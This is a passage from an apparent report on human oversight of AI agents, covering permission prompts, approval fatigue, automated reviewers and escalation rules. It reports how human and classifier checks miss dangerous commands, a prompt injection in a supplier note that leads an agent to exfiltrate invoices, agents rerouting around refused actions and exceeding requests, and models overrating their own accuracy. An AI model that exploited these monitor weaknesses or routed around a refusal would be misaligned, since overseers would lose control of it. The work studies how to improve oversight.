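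Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 physicians in the earlier version of the study had to work without textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, the physicians who could use reference materials scored 36% instead of 22%, so the lack of textbooks explains only a small part of the gap between the physicians and the AI. The lack of colleagues might explain more. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this difficult, and the study tested neither.

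Simulated cases also leave out the patient, who might look frightened, forget a symptom or refuse a test. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases came only from admitted patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The study measured whether the diagnosis was right, but did not follow treatment or recovery. It also compared doctors with AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors who reviewed the AI's diagnoses would correct more of them than they spoiled.

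### Noticing an error and correcting it

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested people who reviewed an AI's work. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and rated each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's rating and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, but the experts did not know that the researchers had changed some of its ratings by at least two points. After discarding doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors.

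The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors of four points but only 29% of errors of two points. These conditions were fairly favourable, since the experts had already formed their own view and could have found every planted error by watching the video. Someone who sees only an agent's draft might do worse.

The experts seldom changed their ratings, revising 17% where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. Keeping their ratings was sensible where the AI was wrong, but it meant they made little use of the AI where it was right. Even so, their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 on the ratings that the researchers had not altered. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

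The 44% and 10% figures help to show when a reviewer would do more harm than good, even if the reviewer's time were free. Let p again be the AI's error rate and k the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and let f be the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the review reduces harm only if

p × k > (1 − p) × f

If a reviewer corrects 44% of the AI's errors (k) and overturns 10% of its correct decisions (f), review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 22 errors but overturns 95 correct decisions. Dong and colleagues' experts only recorded their disagreement, so these figures show what could happen if reviewers acted on every doubt. A second look at disputed cases would lower f. If wrongly refusing a request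 is much worse than wrongly granting one, an officer who reviews only refusals may be worth having even if the AI's error rate is lower. But as the AI improves, reviewers will find it harder to help unless they improve too.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

All these studies depend on a standard of correctness, which many institutional decisions lack. Bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' city had an unusually narrow task, because the law required them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long employees stayed in the job, which mattered to the firms but is only one part of being a good employee. Even diagnoses can be uncertain. According to Libnanews, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases prepared for testing systems such as MAI-DxO and corrected the official diagnosis in 13.

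Robbins's distinction between outputs people can and can't check also applies within medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, Shahriar contrasts identifying coeliac disease from a biopsy with the messier work of agreeing on a sensible plan with a patient.

In the teaching-video study, whether the AI should decide alone seems to depend partly on whose ratings count as correct. The experts' unaided ratings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One researcher set the reference ratings after reading both the experts' and the AI's comments. The AI's average error against those ratings was 0.55 points, compared with 0.73 for experts who had its help. Measured against the average of the experts' unaided ratings, the AI's error was 0.85 and the assisted experts' was 0.68. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI's figures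 cover more ratings and the experts had helped to form the average.

This is a good reason not to apply the bail results to a bereavement request, but it doesn't show that people decide such requests better. The objection from noise also still applies, because if two students in the same position get two days and ten days, one of them has a fair complaint even if nobody can say which number was right. Robbins regards disagreement as part of evaluation, which is persuasive when a committee argues a case out but less so when the result depends on which officer opened the email.

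### What people know and systems do not

A person may have relevant information that the system lacks. In the bail study, 10% of the judges did better than the tool when they overruled it. These judges used the facts in the tool's score in much the same way as the others, so their advantage seems to have come from other information. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

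It would be hard to base a policy on this minority of better judges. They had about as many years of experience as the others, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of cases to identify them, and a student-support office with six officers will never have that many.

Much of the extra information the judges had was also in a written report, and they usually decided before speaking to the defendant. The tool only added up points for certain facts and ignored the rest of the report. An agent could read the whole report, though it might also give too much weight to the wrong details.

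The argument is stronger when the information isn't in any file. Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE on 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston practice in 2025. A doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervisors found one hallucination and clarified medical points in five conversations. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than the chatbot's. Unlike AMIE, the physicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record. Likewise, an officer who has met a student several times may know that the student plays down their problems.

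### Unusual cases and repeated errors

The bail judges and hiring managers were already choosing which cases to treat as exceptions, and on average they chose badly. This weakens the common hope that a human reviewer will catch the failures in unusual cases that a good average can hide. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was also larger on the difficult journal cases (47 percentage points) than on the emergency admissions (about 34). That doesn't prove that AI handles every unusual case well, since the journal cases are ones that doctors have managed to solve.

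Some evidence favours human judgement. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a medical assistant that did well on written questions from primary care. Experienced doctors outperformed it in simulated video appointments, especially at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. A hospital that looked only at the written results could miss this weakness. There is therefore better reason to leave a decision to a human when tests have shown that the AI handles that kind of case badly than when a reviewer only feels that the case is unusual.

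A single system can also repeat an error everywhere. Suppose each of ten officers independently has a 10% chance of misreading a new rule about bereavement. On average one of them will get it wrong, and it is almost impossible that all ten will. If an agent with the same 10% chance misread the rule, it would apply the mistake to every student. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but the agent is far more likely to get every decision wrong.

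The bail and hiring studies measure average results, so they don't test this argument. The teaching-video study offers a little evidence. Its AI system overrated visual qualities by an average of 0.67 points. With a different company's model, the average overrating nearly disappeared, but both models overrated the videos' factual accuracy. A second model may therefore catch some repeated errors and miss others.

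People repeat one another's errors too. All 12 experts accepted a video's claim that DNA replication happens during the first stage of meiosis, when it happens earlier, but the AI detected the mistake. Repeated errors are a good reason to check samples of an agent's decisions for patterns, but a weaker reason to involve a person in each decision, because patterns are hard to spot one case at a time.

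### Which arguments for reserved decisions survive

An institution can no longer assume that a person will make a decision more accurate. It needs a reason to think that its own staff will improve its own agent's decisions of the kind in question. The best reason is that the person can learn something the agent can't, for example by examining a patient or talking to a student. Another is that the agent has a high error rate, or an unknown one in cases where a mistake would have severe consequences, and reviewers have shown that they catch its errors without overturning too many of its good decisions.

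The evidence in this section does not refute arguments for human judgement that do not rest on accuracy, such as the claim that people should be judged by someone who could be in their place. But it shows that acting on those arguments might lead to worse outcomes. Someone who wants judges to decide bail for that reason may have to accept more missed hearings and new arrests, or more people in jail. Bereavement requests have no measure of accuracy, so any harm is harder to establish. A university could reasonably reserve the decision for a person on principle, though it would still have to explain why two grieving students received different answers.

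## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt asks a person to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. This is the simplest form of human oversight, and many commercial agents rely on it. It prevents harm only if the person can tell a harmful action from a harmless one, and can still do so after answering a hundred prompts. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

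### From the request to the answer

A prompt appears when the model requests an action that the harness won't run without approval. Products differ in which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, and requests approval when it needs to go outside. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without requesting approval.

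The person approving an action usually sees a command or the name of a tool, with buttons to allow or refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the incidents. In 80 incidents, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

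If the person approves an action, the harness runs it, and the permission may remain after the action is finished. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, had permission to delete files in a folder, the user couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but the old session still had it when reopened.

If the person rejects an action, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Suppose a student-support officer refuses to let the agent email a lecturer about a student's illness. The agent might put the same information in a note on the marking list, which the officer has not forbidden. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

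### What the person would need to know

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the user must remember the restriction, know what is in the file and connect the two.

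Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better prompt would help. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
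| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each display. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. At that speed, someone who answered 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them.

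### Approval fatigue

The volunteers only had to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. At work, prompts interrupt other tasks, and nearly all of them are harmless. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

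In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Focusing on these requests is a reasonable way to save effort if dangerous requests look unusual, but it would not help with one that looks ordinary, such as the request involving report.csv.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently do refuse when they are shown something they can assess and care about, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design.

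According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Rules written in advance may still leave people with prompts to answer, since participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) set most of their rules to "ask".

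### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

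The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed level.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so a person who clicks through prompts in this way adds very little as a second check.

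There are reasons to be cautious about the 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer with years of work on the same computer might read more carefully. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who knew their job was to judge requests, refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the shortest description. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the gap suggests Anthropic measured how people treat an interruption more than how well they can recognise danger.

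The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, an early version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is low enough to make the classifier useful. But everyone agrees that a clearly dangerous command should not run, so the result doesn't show that a classifier would be better than an officer at deciding whether a grieving student should have ten more days.

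Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

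### Work that looks right

A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but many of an agent's mistakes look like good work. For example, an agent might miscount a student's earlier extensions and draft a polite refusal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect, which made the automatic tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

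Participants readily noticed the visible defects, since they couldn't move on until the tests passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

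Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so the failures did not come from idleness. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

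Checking therefore depends on having some idea of what might be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Failure seemed to sharpen people's attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is a weak result. If it holds, even a short run of good work from an agent could undo the effect of a warning.

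### When a clearer display misleads

One response is to make the agent's work easier to inspect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the existing display, a long account of the agent's steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which three participants noticed.

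In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this reasoning, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain an error, such as a wrong price.

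For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the agent's record. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. They found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they also became more confident, especially when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants, but they don't suggest that the display improved people's judgement.

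This may be because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' display used a separate record of what the agent had done, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with a plain log. An overseer should therefore get the facts from a source that the agent doesn't write. Even that may not be enough, because Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct statements, so their study doesn't show how many would have caught a false one.

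### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when Claude Code starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

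Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, which would move them from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users who have switched off the approval prompts can also object only by interrupting. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17% of all interruptions, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

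Anthropic argues from these figures that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but its later experiment with the testers supports it. The usage data give less support to the idea that watching an agent works better than approving each action, because they come mostly from programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that in other fields, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

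### Letting a second model approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which reasons carefully about any that a fast filter flags as suspicious. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

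OpenAI also offers a separate reviewer for Codex. The main agent's job is to complete the task, which OpenAI argues puts pressure on it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A reviewer whose only job is to decide whether an action should run doesn't face the same pressure.

An automated reviewer can sensibly take over questions that have an agreed answer and can be settled from the available records, such as whether a command would delete the only copy of a file or whether a recipient is on an approved list. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. In 120 runs designed to lead one agent astray, the monitor cut the number with unauthorised actions from 52 to six. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. At the university, such a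 check would probably be better than a tired officer at making sure that medical evidence goes to the right examiner.

Consent is harder to check. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what it was asked to do, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, which is information the classifier lacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person when the monitor cannot tell whether an action is allowed, and stating what evidence is missing.

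Other questions stay with people because there is no agreed answer for a reviewer to apply. An automated reviewer could confirm that the student-support agent has the authority to refuse a request and has quoted the rule correctly, but an officer would have to judge from the student's letter and the facts whether the refusal is fair. An officer who gets a "Send refusal?" prompt after fifty other prompts that day would probably treat it like the rest.

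Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if reviewers are more thorough than the testers in its experiment, who missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In October 2026 the company announced that automated review would become the default in most of its other apps for the same plans, although its published results covered only Claude Code.

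### Who oversees the reviewer

Somebody has to decide what an automated reviewer should block and find out what it misses. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, and let 17 dangerous ones through. A person who checked only the blocked actions would see nearly five false alarms for each real danger, which could bring back approval fatigue, and would see none of the 17 misses. Random samples of the allowed actions would find few of the misses, since only about one allowed action in 5,900 would be dangerous. Complaints and reversed decisions are more likely to reveal them.

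An institution can also test the reviewer as Anthropic tested people, by planting dangerous requests and counting how many it approves. Such tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with an automated code reviewer, which it tested on faults that people had already found. The test could show whether the reviewer found those faults again, but not whether its new findings were right. If the reviewer and the agent come from the same developer, they may also share blind spots.

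The people responsible also need to know when an automated reviewer is in use. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved actions by itself, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. In Codex, by contrast, automated review was off until the user turned it on. An institution's records should show whether a person or a model approved each action, so that officers don't have to explain approvals they never gave.

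Anthropic lets deployers add categories of action that the classifier must never approve, and lets administrators turn automated review off. At the university, IT staff would probably control those settings. They would know which commands can wipe a database, but they would need the head of student services to tell them which letters the agent must never send without an officer's decision.

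## Setting rules and checkpoints before an agent acts

An institution can settle more of an agent's actions in advance instead of approving them one at a time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this anticipatory oversight. A person specifies rules, values and conditions for handing cases over, the agent acts within them, and the person inspects what it did and revises the specification. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every action loses the benefit of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened. They would keep some intervention during the work, at points set in the specification.

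### What the person writes down

Baum and colleagues call the specification a normative agenda, which has four parts. The first is a list of the agent's purposes, which at the university might include answering quickly and treating students alike, with the head of student services deciding which comes first if they conflict. Authorisation boundaries set which records the agent may read and which letters it may send. Considerations are the values that should guide it when no rule settles a case, for example that students shouldn't lose out because they are too embarrassed to give details. Escalation triggers are the conditions for handing a case to an officer, such as low confidence, an unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes or a gradual shift in the agent's decisions.

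A new officer would learn much of this from colleagues, and a manager could ask whether the officer saw why it mattered. An agent doesn't absorb an office's habits this way, and correcting it in conversation may not change what it does next week. The office therefore has to write down things it never needed to before. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to get this right the first time. The head can find expectations missing from the agenda by reading the agent's decisions, and students who object may point out others.

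### Near and distant reasons

A near reason bears on a single action, as when the agent refuses an extension because the student attached no doctor's note. A distant reason is a plan, value or commitment that bears on many actions, such as the university's commitment to treating new students fairly. Baum and colleagues call these reasons proximal and distal, and take the distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. In their example, a self-driving car may brake and merge correctly all the way home and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

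An agent can have a good immediate reason for every action and still work against a longer-term goal. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's diary. It declines a meeting only when the slot is taken or the topic is minor, but students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it refuses are students who need supervision. The student-support agent could have a similar effect if it refused every request without a doctor's note, because most of the refusals would go to students who have just moved to the city and haven't registered with a doctor.

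An agent can respond to a distant reason only if someone puts that reason into a usable form before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues hold that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. The head could test this by adding a paragraph about new students to the agenda and running last term's requests through the agent again. If the agent gives the same students the same refusals, the paragraph has no effect.

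### Four ways the arrangement can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by the stage at which they arise.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the student-support office |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person leaves something important out of the agenda | The head writes nothing about students who can't yet see a doctor |
| Translation | The agenda is sound, but the software doesn't put it into a form the agent can use | "Refer any bereavement to an officer" becomes a search for the word "died", which misses "we lost my gran" |
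| Compliance | The agent has the agenda in a usable form but doesn't keep to it | The agent identifies a bereavement and refuses the request anyway |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | Refusals of new students build up in a log that no one reads |

On their account, the person in charge answers for a poor specification and careless inspection. The developer answers for failures of translation and compliance, and for a log that is too confusing to inspect. They add that the person in charge owes an explanation even when nobody was at fault.

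This division assumes that one person is in charge of the agent, and Baum and colleagues leave institutions for later work. At the university, the head writes the agenda, IT staff may build the search for bereavements, and officers read the log. The university would have to decide in advance who is responsible for the missing phrase. It would also need to keep old versions of the agenda and the software to identify what failed, because the grieving student gets the same refusal whichever failure caused it.

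### Whether the control is real

Agendas, logs and review meetings can make people look as if they are in control when they aren't. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer three ways to tell the difference. A real agenda includes reasons and exceptions, while one made for show is a flat list. Real inspection means looking for patterns across many actions, not just filing a record of each. And when control is real, the person in charge stays answerable for the results whether or not the paperwork is complete. Baum and colleagues accept that none of this prevents an illusion of control, and claim only that it makes the illusion identifiable.

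This modest answer works only if somebody checks the agenda and the log. A student who receives a refusal sees neither, and the head may have no time to read them. Baum and colleagues warn that an unsupported person will fail at this work even if the software is sound. They also think current agents probably don't meet the requirements of their account. They conclude that institutions should delay using high-risk agents if that is true and if effective oversight of those agents needs this kind of control.

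### What people do with standing rules

A standing rule covers a whole class of actions, which it allows, forbids or refers to a person. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the agent's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, were overreach.

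One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer had not allowed. These ten included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| How people decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time deciding |
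|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Only what the AI reviewer passed on | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| By standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and the AI reviewer was smaller and could be due to chance.

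Most of the rules only put off the decision, since people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent then asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules.

Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who saw the prompts, since anyone who chose "never" for a class of action stopped receiving prompts about it. But this can't explain why standing rules blocked less in total, because the total includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan could not determine the cause. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

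Participants may have welcomed some of the overreach, since Yan defined it by what the task required and a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance. All 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport approved the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task, and they later approved 24 of the 56 cases of overreach that matched an earlier answer of "never".

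The clearest missed opportunity was a "never" rule for private information, which only ten of 35 people chose. The agent never needed this information, so the rule would have blocked every request for it without hindering its work. But these people had no way of knowing what the agent would ask for. The head of student services has more to go on, because the office has years of old requests and can check which ones a draft rule would block before adopting it.

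People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so the head can't rely on that feeling to tell whether the office's rules work.

### Why people refused more than in Anthropic's test

The people who decided on every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants knew their job was to supervise, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. They read plain-language descriptions of actions involving familiar things such as money and messages. Anthropic's testers were not warned to look for danger and encountered it only once.

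In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, and players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands. Technical wording alone therefore can't explain Anthropic's low figure, and tiredness can't either, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The likelier causes are how often threats appeared and whether people were looking for them. However, the game doesn't separate these two causes, and its players may have known more about security than most people.

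Suspicion also led the players to refuse safe commands, including a routine one for clearing out old files, which they refused 45% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Nobody could work like that for long in an office where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so Yan's 60% is probably too optimistic for daily use. But a "never" rule works as well on the thousandth action as on the first, so firm rules might compare better with case-by-case approval over a year than they did over 18 actions.

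### Rules that allow too much

Programmers often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while its automated reviewer is on.

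Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user always approves. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than preference. A rule based on a tired officer's approvals would make a bad habit permanent. The office would do better to base its rules on a sample of cases that officers had time to discuss.

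### When the agent should hand a case over

Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a person when a stated condition is met. The obvious condition is that the agent isn't sure enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out how sure it should be. If a person's time costs c and a wrong decision costs L, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

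1 − c / L

If a mistake costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75%. For the bereavement refusal, where the person's time costs £5 and a mistake costs £2,000, it is 99.75%. Both figures assume that the person always decides correctly. If the officer catches half the mistakes, the threshold for the refusal falls to 99.5%.

The formula works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions people had already made, such as approving loans and flagging abusive comments. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. They also differed in caution. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate at about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious a mistake would be and allowing it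 more reasoning raised its share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to 87%.

Newer models have replaced these, so the exact thresholds no longer matter much. But because the thresholds differed even between models from the same company, a deployer should measure them again whenever it changes the model. A threshold of 99.5% also requires more precise self-knowledge than any of these results suggest the models have. For grave decisions, it is safer to use a condition that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as sending every refusal to an officer if the student has mentioned a death.

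The timing of human intervention also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with a customer-service agent on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Software passed a chat to a worker if the agent couldn't solve the problem or the customer became frustrated. Workers maintained service quality when the problem was technical, but had less success with frustrated customers. They sent those customers fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution.

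Workers who took over on their own initiative, before frustration had built up, did better. They may have chosen chats that were easier to put right, and agents have improved a great deal since 2024. Still, the result suggests that an angry second email is a poor trigger for escalation, because by then the student has already had a refusal and the officer has to start by apologising.

### How far apart checkpoints can be

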